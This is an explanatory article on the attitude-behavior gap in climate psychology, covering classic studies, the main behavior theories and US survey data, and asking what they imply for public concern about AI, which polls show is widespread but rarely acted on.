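# The attitude-behavior gap in climate psychology and what it implies for public concern about AI

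## What the attitude-behavior gap is and why it is compared with concern about AI

In September 2026, 64% of US adults said that artificial intelligence (AI) was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Two weeks later, the same pollsters asked a separate sample which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI and 85% named the economy.

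Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, since the questions differ and neither answer records anything a person did. Still, widespread worry that has little effect on behavior is familiar to psychologists from climate change. They call the difference between what people say they value or worry about and what they do the attitude-behavior gap.

*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) uses "attitude" in the strict sense of an overall evaluation of something, roughly as good or bad. An intention is a decision to act. Climate researchers tend to use "attitude" more loosely to include worry, concern and values, which is why many of them call the attitude-behavior gap the "value-action gap." Hot or Cool's *Attitude-Behavior Gap*, a reference entry on sustainable consumption, also lists "intention-behavior gap" as a synonym. Its example is a rule of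 thumb that 30% of consumers intend to buy ethical goods while 3% buy them. But a shopper who intends to buy has gone further than one who merely approves, so "intention-behavior gap" is worth keeping as a separate term for the difference between what people say they will do and what they do.

### From hotel desks to climate change

Histories of the attitude-behavior gap usually start with Richard LaPiere, a sociologist who traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Asians was open and common. He recorded how 251 hotels and restaurants received them, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and of the 128 that answered, 92% said no. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the first systematic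 study of how attitudes relate to behavior.

LaPiere's study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The psychologist Ronald Dillehay pointed out in 1973 that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. The letter also asked about a whole group in the abstract, while the clerk met two particular people accompanied by LaPiere. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) goes further and argues that most readers have misunderstood the study. It defines a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and argues that LaPiere exposed the difference between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures. On this account, the hotel keepers' behavior was consistent with their attitudes, and the letter measured those attitudes badly. Opinion polls, on AI or anything else, could have the same problem.

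Stephen Corey's 1937 study avoids Dillehay's objection because it measured attitudes and behavior in the same people. Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester and then let them score their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and whether they cheated. Ajzen and colleagues count at least 45 studies of this general kind by the late 1960s, on subjects from job satisfaction to labor union meetings.

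In an influential 1969 review of the studies, Allan Wicker wrote that correlations between attitudes and actions are "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. At .30, differences in attitude account for about 9% of the differences in behavior. Wicker also doubted that people have stable attitudes at all.

Some psychologists replied that Wicker had relied on experiments and neglected surveys, where the link looked stronger. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, gave the reply that lasted, which was about measurement. They reviewed the evidence and found strong relations only where the attitude and the behavior matched, at least in their target and in the action concerned. Climate change is a very large subject, while driving to work on Tuesday is a single act with its own reasons for and against. To predict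 whether someone will drive, a researcher has to ask about their attitude to driving to work, not just their view of climate change.

Asking about specific behaviors can produce trivial findings. Kollmuss and Agyeman (2002) point out in *Mind the Gap* that it is rather meaningless to discover that a person who dislikes walking in the rain will take the car. The gap also remains. Conner and Norman combine 426 tests, most of which asked people about a specific behavior such as exercising regularly, and find an average correlation of .30 between attitude and later behavior. Even with better measurement, the average is only the value that Wicker thought studies rarely exceeded. It falls to .14 after accounting for how people were already behaving, and this lower figure is more relevant to anyone hoping to change people's habits by changing their attitudes.

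Environmental researchers met the same problem. In the early 1970s they assumed that knowledge would produce concern and concern would produce action. Research soon showed that this was usually wrong, but governments kept running campaigns based on the assumption. Kollmuss and Agyeman cite Britain's "Save It" energy campaign of the mid-1970s and "Are You Doing Your Bit?" of 1998. In 1999 J. Blake used the phrase "value-action gap" and sorted the obstacles to action into individuality (a person's temperament and competing attitudes), responsibility (the feeling that one cannot influence the matter or should not have to) and practicality (lack of time, money or information). In the community Blake described, distrust of local and national government also made people less willing to do what officials recommended.

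Kollmuss and Agyeman's review, now a standard reference, describes a few of the most influential models of environmental behavior. They note that many hundreds of studies had produced no definitive explanation of the gap. They also use themselves as an example, since both had strong environmental views but flew from the United States to Europe every year to see their families.

A later chapter, *The Belief–Action Gap in Environmental Psychology* (2022), argues that a gap between a general belief and a particular act is to be expected, and is neither strange nor irrational, given poor measurement, ignorance of which acts matter, practical obstacles and social pressures.

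### Three places where concern can stall

Someone who is worried about AI might never decide to do anything about it. They might decide to write to their senator in support of a bill but never do it, or they might send the letter and the bill might fail anyway. From outside, all three cases look like concern that had no effect, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

Most general worry about AI seems likely to stop before it becomes an intention, because it isn't tied to a particular action. Conner and Norman report an average correlation of .51 between attitudes and intentions, the strongest link in the chain, but that again is mostly for attitudes toward a specific behavior. People who think AI is moving too fast may not know what they would do about it, unlike people who think regular exercise is good for them. Other demands also compete for their time and money, and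 Blake's barriers of individuality and responsibility apply at this step.

The average correlation between intention and action is .42. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) examines how often people carry out their intentions and what gets in the way. The best summary figures come from health research. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) reports that in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while a median of only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway.

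It is unclear whether these proportions hold for climate or AI, because writing a letter to a senator benefits the writer less clearly than exercise benefits the person who exercises.

Psychologists pay much less attention to the step from action to result, and mostly stop measuring once the behavior has happened. Strictly speaking, this step lies outside the attitude-behavior gap, but it affects the earlier steps because a person who expects no result has a reason never to form the intention. Kollmuss and Agyeman describe people with an "external locus of control", who believe that only powerful others can bring about change and are therefore much less likely to act. These people are sometimes right. Kollmuss and Agyeman grant that the direct effect of recycling or driving less can be very small, and they cite the sociologists Michael Redclift and Ted Benton, who argue that appeals to "us"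 to change our lifestyles fail because the power to make a difference is so unevenly spread.

### Household action and political action

Flying less is a household action, meaning private behavior that changes a person's own contribution to a problem. Writing to a legislator in favor of a fuel tax is a political action, meant to change laws, companies or other people. Kollmuss and Agyeman make nearly the same distinction between "direct" and "indirect" environmental action, and they say their review is mostly about direct action.

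Public action and household behavior need not go together. Louise Chawla interviewed environmental professionals in the United States and Norway about what had led them to that work. They were very active, but, as Kollmuss and Agyeman observe, their public commitment does not necessarily mean that they recycled more or drove less. The German sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer found that environmentally aware people would make small sacrifices such as recycling but tended to balk at larger ones. These people still seemed more willing than others to accept political changes such as higher fuel taxes. A study that measured only their driving would miss this willingness. Kollmuss and Agyeman suggest, tentatively, that attitudes may influence political action more than household action.

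The distinction between household and political action matters for AI because useful household actions are much harder to identify there than in climate. Skipping a flight avoids at least a few emissions, but it is far less clear that giving up a chatbot makes a dangerous AI system less likely. If most of what an individual can do about AI is political, then climate research on household behavior, such as thermostat use and recycling, may be the wrong research to apply to AI.

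### Opinion and salience

A person's opinion on an issue is different from its salience, which is how high the issue ranks among the things that person thinks about or votes on. Someone can sincerely believe that AI is developing too fast and still rank the issue below rent, health care and many other things.

How low AI ranks among voters' concerns depends on how the pollster asks. The 35% in the October poll came from a question that let people name many issues. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) let voters pick only a first and a second most important issue facing the country, and 4% picked AI, compared with 45% for the cost of living. The environment and climate change together reached 6%, only two points above AI after decades of public argument about climate.

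People can rank an issue low and still be concerned about it. Diekmann and Axel Franzen compared surveys from richer and poorer countries, in work that Kollmuss and Agyeman discuss. People in poorer countries ranked the environment low among the most pressing problems, but when they rated how severe each problem was, they rated it high, as people in richer countries did. An issue can fall in a ranking because another problem got worse.

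### What the comparison is meant to test

Psychologists have studied why concern about climate change so often leads to little action and what sometimes prompts people to act, and their findings may also apply to concern about AI. Kollmuss and Agyeman list features of environmental damage that keep people from engaging with it: nobody can see greenhouse gases accumulate, the change is gradual, the systems are complex, and most people know of it only secondhand. Much of this also fits the larger risks that people associate with AI. In both cases, a small number of companies and governments hold most of the power to change course. The most obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that households can take few actions on AI. Another is that many people use AI themselves and form opinions from direct experience, which nobody can do with the global mean temperature.

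"Dormant concern" is a useful neutral label for the pattern in the polls, in which people tell pollsters they are worried but the worry seldom affects how they vote, spend or take part in politics. In the case of AI, this pattern has at least three possible interpretations.

People who are concerned but do not act may be willing to act and lack a way to do it. Someone who would take the bus cannot do so where there is no service. Similarly, people worried about AI may want to do something but see nothing worth doing. If so, many people who now do nothing should act when offered a concrete and credible way to do so.

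Concern about AI may instead be a shallow answer to a survey question. Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists pressure and guides what people do, and Conner and Norman treat that strength as a main reason why some attitudes predict behavior and others don't. A respondent who had not thought about AI before the survey can still say that it is moving too fast. Hot or Cool raises a related worry that people now feel they ought to express concern about the environment. Even real alarm can fade. After the Chernobyl accident, an overwhelming majority of Swiss people opposed nuclear energy, but a later vote on a ten-year halt to new reactors passed only narrowly. If concern about AI is shallow, answers should shift with the wording of the question, and few people would use a new way to act on that concern.

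The last possibility is that people are reasonably leaving the matter to others. Someone with a job, one vote and no technical training might sensibly conclude that regulators and engineers should deal with AI. Kollmuss and Agyeman call the climate version delegation and describe it less charitably, as a way to escape guilt by blaming industry or politicians, though they concede in a note that some people have far more influence than others. People who leave AI to others can still have strong and lasting concern about it. But they need somebody to leave it to, and in the September poll 39% of adults said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

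Different interpretations may fit different people. A single poll will not distinguish between them, because a frustrated activist, an indifferent respondent and someone who deliberately leaves the issue to others can all say that AI is moving too fast and that they have done nothing about it. Researchers would also need to know what these people do when offered a way to act, and whether they give the same answer six months later.

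## Theories of how attitudes turn into action

A person can have a favorable attitude toward an action and still have strong reasons not to take it. Theories of the attitude-behavior gap differ on what else determines whether that person acts. The theory of planned behavior adds social pressure and confidence in one's ability to act, value-belief-norm theory adds a sense of moral duty, and the social identity model of collective action adds identification with a group. The low-cost hypothesis and the Campbell paradigm add only the difficulty or expense of the action. If either is right, much of the gap does not show that people are inconsistent.

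### The theory of planned behavior

The social psychologist Icek Ajzen developed the theory of planned behavior by extending an earlier theory he had built with Martin Fishbein. Its central concept is intention, meaning how hard a person is willing to try (Ajzen, 1991). Intention depends on the person's attitude toward the behavior, the social pressure they feel to do it or not (the "subjective norm"), and their belief that they are able to do it ("perceived behavioral control").

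Each of these rests on more particular beliefs. To get an attitude, a researcher lists the outcomes that a person expects from the behavior, multiplies the strength of each belief by how good or bad the person considers that outcome, and adds up the products:

attitude = (belief 1 × evaluation 1) + (belief 2 × evaluation 2) + …

A commuter is thinking about cycling to work. She rates the likelihood of each outcome from 1 (unlikely) to 3 (very likely), giving 3 to saving money, 2 to arriving late and 1 to making any difference to the climate. She also rates how good or bad each outcome would be from −3 to +3, giving them +2, −3 and +3 in the same order. Multiplying each pair of ratings and adding the results gives an attitude of 6 − 6 + 3 = 3, which is mildly favorable. She cares more about the climate than about the money, but the climate contributes half as much to the total because she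 doubts that her commute affects it.

The other two parts have the same form. For the subjective norm, the researcher multiplies how far she thinks her partner or her colleagues would approve by how much she wants to go along with them. For perceived control, the researcher multiplies how often she expects an obstacle such as heavy rain by how much it would hinder her. The theory then combines the three:

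intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm + w₃ × perceived behavioral control

Researchers estimate the weights from the data, and Ajzen expects them to differ between behaviors, so that sometimes only attitudes matter and sometimes all three do. This makes the theory flexible but hard to disprove, since almost any set of weights is compatible with it.

Intention leads to behavior only if the person is free to act on it. Ajzen therefore proposes that perceived control affects behavior both directly and through intention. One reason is that, of two people who equally intend to learn to ski, the one who expects to succeed is more likely to persist. The other is that perceived control can stand in for actual control, which researchers rarely measure. For example, people who believe they can't take the bus are often right because no bus is available.

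That second reason holds only if people judge their control accurately. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, doubt that people usually do, given the research on illusions of control. When the two researchers asked Ajzen about this, he replied that if perceived control is inaccurate, "all kinds of possibilities open up".

The result of the multiplication also depends on which numbers the researcher uses for the scale. If beliefs are scored from −1 to +1 instead of from 1 to 3, the commuter's attitude score becomes 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. She now seems to be against cycling, though her beliefs haven't changed. Rescaling can also change how people in a sample rank against each other. David French and Matthew Hankins made this criticism in *The expectancy-value muddle in the theory of planned behaviour* (2003). Many researchers avoid the problem by asking people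 directly how good or bad cycling to work would be, but they then learn less about people's reasons.

### Measuring attitude and behavior at the same level

Ajzen kept the rule from his earlier work with Fishbein that a measure of attitude must match the behavior it is meant to predict, and extended it to measures of intention and perceived control. If the behavior is donating money to the Red Cross, questions about donating money in general or about helping the Red Cross are too broad.

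Attitudes toward a specific behavior can predict it much better than general attitudes do. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard found in 1979 that women's general attitudes to contraception had almost no correlation with whether they used the pill (.08), while a more specific measure of attitude correlated at .57. In Ajzen's theory, general concern about the climate affects cycling only by influencing beliefs about cycling.

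General attitudes correlate with behavior, but the correlations can overstate how much attitudes affect behavior. Albarracin, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa average the results of meta-analyses on subjects from condom use to recycling in *A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy as Targets*. General attitudes are related to behavior with an odds ratio of 2.58, where 1 would mean no relation. Programs that try to change general attitudes have an odds ratio of only 1.32 for behavior, which the review classes as negligible. Its authors suggest that people may be rationalizing what they already do. For example, someone who already recycles may tell a researcher that recycling is important.

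### How well planned behavior predicts

Armitage and Conner combined 185 studies of the theory of planned behavior published up to the end of 1997. On average, the theory accounted for 39% of the differences between people in intention and 27% of the differences in behavior. Ajzen's own figures from 1991, based on far fewer studies, were about 50% and 26%. Subjective norms were generally weak predictors of intention, which Armitage and Conner blame partly on poor measurement.

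These numbers are respectable for psychology, but they depend on who reports the behavior. The theory explained 31% of the variation in behavior when people described their own and 21% when researchers used observation or records. In 1988, Dick Hessing and colleagues found an extreme case in a study of tax evasion. Attitudes and norms correlated with how much evasion people admitted to but not with what the official documents showed, even though the researchers had worked hard to keep respondents anonymous. Questionnaire studies of green behavior could have the same problem, because a person who wants to look good can change their answers about both attitude and behavior.

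A later review of 237 tests on health behavior, by Rosemary McEachan and colleagues (2011), found that the theory of planned behavior explained 19% of the variance in behavior. The theory did worse over longer periods, outside student samples, and when researchers measured behavior objectively. All three conditions apply to the behavior that matters for the climate.

### The call to retire the theory

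In 2014 the health psychologists Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares published an editorial proposing that their field retire the theory of planned behavior. Their main complaint was that some of its claims are false, rather than that it predicts behavior poorly. They especially disputed the claim that every outside influence on behavior, such as age or income, works through the theory's own variables. In studies of physical activity, age, social position, health and surroundings still predict how much people move after researchers account for the theory's variables.

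They also pointed out that nearly all the evidence was correlational. In one of the few experiments, published in 2009, Sniehotta gave students different combinations of messages about using the university's sports facilities. The message about the benefits improved attitudes but not intentions or attendance. The message about other people's approval improved the perceived norm and intentions but not attendance. The message about overcoming obstacles raised recorded attendance, but without changing perceived control or intention, the only routes by which it could have worked according to the theory.

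The editorial received many replies. Hagger (2015), in *Retired or Not, the Theory of Planned Behaviour Will Always Be With Us*, recalls when any mention of the theory at a conference drew groans because so many studies were nearly identical. Hagger sent the editorial to ten leading researchers, and all ten agreed to comment. Hagger thinks the theory has become a starting point for newer models, and that its lasting contribution is the central place it gave to intention.

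Ajzen (2014), in *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well*, replied that he built the theory to explain and predict behavior, not to explain how to change it. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, makes a similar defense and attributes most failed interventions to poor use of the theory.

This answers the complaint that the theory gives campaign designers little guidance. It answers the sports experiment less well, because a theory that explains behavior should explain why attendance rose. One experiment with a few messages is weak evidence for abandoning the theory, but critics can fairly ask why there were so few others after two decades.

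In 2025, Naskar and Lindahl still described the theory as the pre-eminent social-psychological theory for predicting intentions and behavior. However, a transport journal's *Note on the use of social-psychological theories in (travel behavior) research* says the journal will no longer consider papers that only apply such a theory to one more behavior or technology.

### From values to felt obligation

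In the theory of planned behavior, the commuter weighs what cycling would do for her. But many people describe their environmental behavior as something they ought to do, and Paul Stern and his colleagues made this sense of obligation the center of value-belief-norm theory.

In his work on altruism in the 1970s, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz argued that people feel a duty to help when they believe that a situation threatens others and that they could do something about it. *Toward a Coherent Theory of Environmentally Significant Behavior* (Stern, 2000) extends this idea into a chain that begins with values, especially concern for people outside one's own circle. These values shape a general view of nature as fragile and easily upset by human activity, which researchers call the New Ecological Paradigm. That view leads to beliefs about specific harms, then to a belief that one's own actions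 could reduce them, and finally to a "personal norm", the feeling of being obliged to act.

A woman who values other species may come to believe that warming will destroy coral reefs. If she also believes that she can do something to prevent it, she should feel obliged to act. If she thinks nothing she does will matter, she feels no obligation and does nothing, even though her values are just as strong. The theory therefore explains some inaction without assuming that people are insincere. Stern adds that people's sense of responsibility may depend on how open the political system is, or seems to be, to public influence.

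Stern and colleagues tested the chain in a 1994 national survey of Americans. Its variables explained 19% of the differences in household behavior such as buying organic produce, 30% of the differences in what they call environmental citizenship, such as writing to officials, and 35% of the differences in policy support. Measures from three rival theories, taken together, explained much less of each. Of the 14 psychological variables in the study, only the personal norm was related to all three kinds of behavior when the others were held constant.

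The highest of these figures is for policy support, which is close to another attitude because it meant telling an interviewer that one would accept much higher taxes or prices. For the most demanding behavior in the survey, taking part in an environmental demonstration, the theory explained only 4%. Younger people and people with lower incomes were more likely to have demonstrated. Stern concludes that activism depends on more than an environmentalist outlook. However, any theory would also have difficulty predicting the answers to a single yes-or-no question about something few people do.

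### Combining duty and decision

Planned behavior and value-belief-norm theory are compatible, and environmental psychologists soon merged them. Bamberg and Möser (2007), in *Twenty years after Hines, Hungerford, and Tomera*, pooled 57 samples and fitted a single model to the combined correlations. Attitude, perceived control and moral norm each contributed to intention and together explained 52% of the variance in it. Intention explained 27% of the variance in behavior, the same figure Armitage and Conner had found for behavior of all kinds. Awareness of environmental problems mattered only indirectly, through feelings such as guilt and beliefs about what is right.

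A sense of duty helps explain who intends to act, but is much less useful for explaining who follows through. *A comprehensive model of the psychology of environmental behaviour* (Klöckner, 2013) pooled 56 data sets and added habit to the model. Habit predicted behavior directly, as did intention and perceived control. A person who has driven to work for ten years may never make a decision about it.

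"Variance explained" measures how well a model predicts which people do more and which do less. It can be high even when the gap between intention and behavior is large. If every person in a sample did exactly half of what they intended, intention would explain all of the variance in behavior.

### Acting as a member of a group

Both theories so far describe a person deciding alone, so they fit choices like setting a thermostat better than joining a protest. One extra person at a march makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds, and those who stay at home also benefit if it does, so someone weighing only their own interests would stay at home.

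In *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (2008), Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears proposed that identifying with a group directly motivates people to act on its behalf. People who identify with a group think about what "we" can do. They are also angrier when the group suffers an injustice, and more inclined to believe in its collective efficacy, meaning its members' ability to bring about a result by acting together. Anger and efficacy each add to the motivation to act. For example, a student who sees herself as part of the generation that will live with the warming may resent the governments that allowed it, and may think that enough striking students could embarrass them into acting.

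Their meta-analysis covered 182 effects from earlier studies, on many causes besides the environment. Action correlated at .38 with identity, .35 with perceived injustice and .34 with efficacy. Each factor alone therefore accounts for 12% to 14% of the variation in action, but these percentages can't be added together because the three factors overlap.

The model fits climate change awkwardly in one respect, because most people who are angry about emissions also produce some, whereas striking workers have a clear opponent in their employer. *Climate change action as a project of identity* (Vesely, Masson and colleagues, 2021) puts less weight on anger and more on what the group stands for. In its account, identifying with a group promotes climate action if the group's members favor such action and believe that the group can achieve something.

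A meta-analysis of 188 articles, with more than 414,000 participants, covered four kinds of identity. Identification with groups that support climate-friendly behavior correlated with that behavior at .51, compared with .15 for groups with no connection to the environment, so a sense of belonging evidently isn't enough on its own.

These correlations are larger than most in this field, partly because Vesely and colleagues corrected them for measurement error. Some of the correlation may also reflect the effect of action on identity, since people who join an environmental group and go to its meetings will probably come to identify with it. The behaviors Vesely and colleagues studied range from recycling to activism, so the result is only partly about the collective action that van Zomeren and colleagues set out to explain.

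### The low-cost hypothesis

Diekmann and Preisendörfer generalized their finding about small and large sacrifices in *Green and greenback* (2003). Their low-cost hypothesis holds that environmental attitudes have less effect on behavior the more money, time or inconvenience the behavior involves. Sorting glass takes a minute, so people can easily act on their convictions. But those convictions have little effect on whether most people sell their car, since doing so may rearrange a family's whole week.

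The hypothesis makes the gap seem less mysterious. Most people act on most of their values when doing so takes little money or effort, and someone who recycles but also drives is doing the same. When a shopper stops buying strawberries because the price has tripled, economists don't conclude that she dislikes them.

Stern supports the pattern with a 1985 study of household energy use by J. Stanley Black and colleagues. Psychological variables accounted for 59% of the variation in thermostat settings that the researchers could explain. Their share fell to 50% for small energy-saving steps such as turning off the heat in unused rooms, 44% for cheap improvements such as caulking, and 25% for major investments such as insulation. Stern hypothesizes from results like these that the more a behavior matters for the environment, the less it may depend on environmental concern.

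However, Stern's account differs from Diekmann and Preisendörfer's for easy behaviors. In work on curbside recycling, Stern and colleagues argued that attitudes matter most when circumstances neither help nor hinder. If a town makes recycling so easy that everybody does it, attitudes no longer predict who recycles. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, found three incompatible claims in the literature: that difficulty strengthens the link between attitude and behavior, that it weakens the link, and that the link is strongest at moderate difficulty.

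### The Campbell paradigm

The psychologist Florian Kaiser extends the argument about how demanding a behavior is, using an idea Donald Campbell published in 1963. Campbell suggested that we can judge a person's attitude by how much they will put up with for its sake. To measure it, a researcher should rank behaviors from easy to hard and see how far up the list each person gets, much as a math test runs from addition to integration.

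Campbell used this idea to reinterpret LaPiere's hotel study. Turning away a polite Chinese couple in person is far harder than writing "no" in reply to a letter, so a moderately prejudiced hotel keeper would refuse by letter but give in at the desk. Hotel keepers would have been truly inconsistent only if they had turned the couple away in person and then written that Chinese guests were welcome.

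In its original form the idea was too rigid. It implied that anyone who does a hard thing always does every easier one, and people aren't that orderly. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, use a model named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, which deals in probabilities:

log-odds of acting = strength of attitude − difficulty of the behavior

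The odds are the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. When strength equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the person is as likely to act as not.

Suppose recycling paper has a difficulty of 0, getting to work without a car has a difficulty of 2, and not owning a car has a difficulty of 3. The numbers are invented, but Kaiser and Wilson report the same order of difficulty. A person whose attitude has a strength of 1 has log-odds of 1, −1 and −2 for the three behaviors, or probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12.

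Out of a hundred people exactly like this, about 73 would recycle and 12 would live without a car. All hundred have the same attitude, and it affects everything they do in the same way, so the difference doesn't need to be explained by hypocrisy or weak will. A newspaper could still truthfully report that most people who say they care about the environment won't give up their cars. Someone with an attitude of strength 3 would have probabilities of 0.95, 0.73 and 0.50, so a strong enough attitude makes up for difficulty. Lowering the difficulty by one unit changes the odds as much as raising the attitude by one.

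Like the low-cost hypothesis, the Campbell paradigm predicts that attitudes make little difference to very costly behavior, but for a different reason. Diekmann and Preisendörfer hold that attitudes lose influence as costs rise. In the Campbell paradigm, attitudes carry the same weight at every level of difficulty, but their effect looks small for the hardest behaviors because hardly anyone performs them, whatever their attitude. Raising a person's attitude from 1 to 2 increases the probability of acting by 0.15 at difficulty 0, by 0.23 at difficulty 2, and by only 0.01 at difficulty 6. A study that compared moderately hard with very hard behaviors would therefore seem to confirm the low-cost hypothesis even if the Campbell paradigm were true. Studying very easy behaviors would distinguish the two theories, because the low-cost hypothesis predicts that attitudes matter most there and the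 Campbell paradigm predicts that they matter little.

The paradigm also treats telling an interviewer that one is worried about the climate as a behavior, and one of the easiest. A "yes" shows that a person's attitude is probably strong enough for an easy behavior, but leaves open whether it is strong enough for a demanding one. Kaiser's group at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg therefore warns against confusing opinions that are easy to express with attitudes that are relevant to behavior.

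This view conflicts with the theory of planned behavior, which treats attitude, norm, control and intention as separate things that influence one another. *How do we know* (Kaiser, 2023) found that 787 respondents' statements of appreciation, expectations about what one should do, intentions and reports of past behavior all fitted on a single scale. If these all measure one thing, then attitude predicts intention in the theory of planned behavior partly because both measure that same thing.

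### The charge of circularity

If a researcher judges living without a car to be difficult only because few people do it, that difficulty can't explain why so few people do it. The same worry applies to attitudes, which the model also infers from behavior. Campbell himself thought the proposal circular, and for decades hardly anyone pursued it.

Kaiser and Wilson reply that the measurement and the prediction can use different behaviors. A researcher estimates people's attitudes from one set of responses and then predicts something outside that set, preferably something that happens later. The data can also contradict the model, which requires the order of difficulty to be about the same for everyone in the population. A researcher applying it properly has to say in advance which behaviors should be harder. If half of a sample found cycling easier than recycling, the data would not fit.

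The demonstration used a survey of 2,257 Americans around the 1984 presidential election. An attitude scale built from 44 judgments of Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, none of which mentioned voting, accounted for 77% of the variation in whom people intended to vote for and 72% of the variation in whom they later said they had voted for. Guessing "Reagan" every time would have been right for 58% of voters, while predictions from the scale were right for 87%.

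This answers the criticism about attitudes well but does little to answer the one about difficulty, because voting for Reagan takes no more effort than voting for Mondale. Kaiser and Wilson concede that they had no theoretical order of difficulty to test in this example. A choice between two well-known candidates is also about the most favorable case in attitude research, so the 72% is not comparable with the 27% that other models achieve for environmental behavior.

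A stronger reply would measure difficulty without counting who acts. Travel suits this well because researchers can look up fares, distances and bus frequency. *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Travel Behavior* (Taube and Kaiser, 2023) reports three studies that treat a traveler's environmental attitude and the difficulty imposed by the transport system as separate influences that add together. Travel also challenges the assumption that behaviors have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Living without a car is a minor nuisance in central Berlin but close to impossible on a remote farm. A single difficulty score for both places would make the farmer look less committed than the Berliner when the real difference is their access to buses.

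## How large the climate gap is in surveys and observed behavior

About half of American adults say they would sign a petition about global warming, but only about one in six had signed one in the previous year. These figures come from *The attitude-behavior gap on climate action* (2024), an analysis by George Mason University and Yale University of six national surveys from March 2021 to October 2023. The researchers asked 6,190 people whether they would take each of four political actions and whether they had done so.

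| Political action on global warming | Would do it | Did it in the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 51% | 16% |
| Donate money to an organization | 31% | 13% |
| Volunteer for an organization | 29% | 6% |
| Write to, email or phone officials | 28% | 8% |

The "would do it" column combines people who answered "definitely" with those who answered "probably", and the second group was much less likely to have acted. Among people who said they would definitely donate, 56% had donated at least once in the past year, compared with 23% of those who said they probably would. For each of the other three actions, at least half of the people willing to do it had not done it at all.

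### Who acts among the willing

Thirty percent of respondents said they would definitely take at least one of the four actions, and half of that 30% had taken at least one. George Mason University says over 100 million people are willing to act. That seems too high, since the surveys covered only adults, and 30% of American adults is about 80 million. The definition of "active" is also a little loose, because it includes someone who would definitely volunteer but has only signed a petition.

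| | Willing and active | Willing but inactive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss global warming with family and friends | 78% | 50% | 23% |
| Hear other people talk about it | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| Hear about it in the media | 71% | 56% | 49% |
| Have family and friends who make an effort to reduce it | 73% | 46% | 28% |
| Have family and friends who think it important that they act | 71% | 59% | 31% |
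| Feel confident that people like them, working together, can affect the federal government | 74% | 61% | 36% |
| Feel confident that people like them, working together, can affect corporations | 62% | 55% | 35% |

Among people willing to act, those who do and those who don't differ most in how much they talk about global warming and in what their family and friends do about it (the descriptive norm). They differ less in what their family and friends think they should do (the injunctive norm) and in collective efficacy. Most of the willing but inactive already think that people like them can affect what the government does, so hopelessness about results is unlikely to be the main reason they don't act.

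### The missing request

Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question. Respondents said how likely they would be to act "if a person you like and respect asked you to", and then how often they had acted in the past year, whether or not anyone had asked. Someone who would write to her senator if a friend asked, but whose friends have never asked, adds to the gap without being inconsistent.

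Requests seem to be rare. In a later survey summarized by Yale (2025), 80% of registered voters said that nobody had ever asked them to contact elected officials about global warming. Fewer said that contacting officials would make no difference (67%), that they were not activists (63%) or that they didn't know which officials to contact (62%). A commentary on the website Resilience about the same series of surveys adds that two-thirds of registered voters, and even 65% of Democrats, had never been contacted by an organization working on global warming.

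A shortage of requests could account for most of the gap between how many people say they would contact an official and how many have. If 28% of people would do so if asked, and somebody has asked 20% of them, then only about 6% would have done it, even if everyone kept their word. The reported figure is 8%. This rough calculation mixes adults with registered voters and assumes that campaigners ask people at random, which they surely don't.

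"Nobody asked me" is an easy excuse to agree with in a questionnaire, and many who agreed with it must also have said contacting officials was pointless. Some may not feel responsible for acting. In Yale's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 67% of registered voters said corporations should do more about global warming, while 45% said they themselves should.

### When researchers make the request themselves

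Kevin Tiede and two colleagues at the University of Erfurt asked people whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and then gave them the chance to do it. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that 37% said they would and 4% did. Everyone was asked to donate, so the gap can't be explained by people not being asked.

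The comparison has other problems. For a household with an income of $60,000, 1% is $600, and few people donate $600 in the middle of an online survey without thinking about it or talking to their partner. Tiede says the pledge and the donation are comparable only to a limited degree, and that more people might give if they had more time and could choose the recipient. The point about time is persuasive, but the choice of recipient probably matters less to the gap, since the pledge question also named WWF and anyone who distrusted the charity could have said no then.

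Mauro Bertolotti, a social psychologist in Milan who was not involved, calls the gap a "rather common finding" but is skeptical of such simplified tests. People in an experiment have expectations about what the researchers want, and may not decide as they would if a charity wrote to them at home. The 4% is therefore better evidence that a "yes" to a hypothetical question can overstate what people will do minutes later, and a poor estimate of how many would ever give. Under the Campbell paradigm, people who said yes but didn't give were not necessarily lying, since saying yes is much easier than donating.

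### How far to trust a stated willingness to pay

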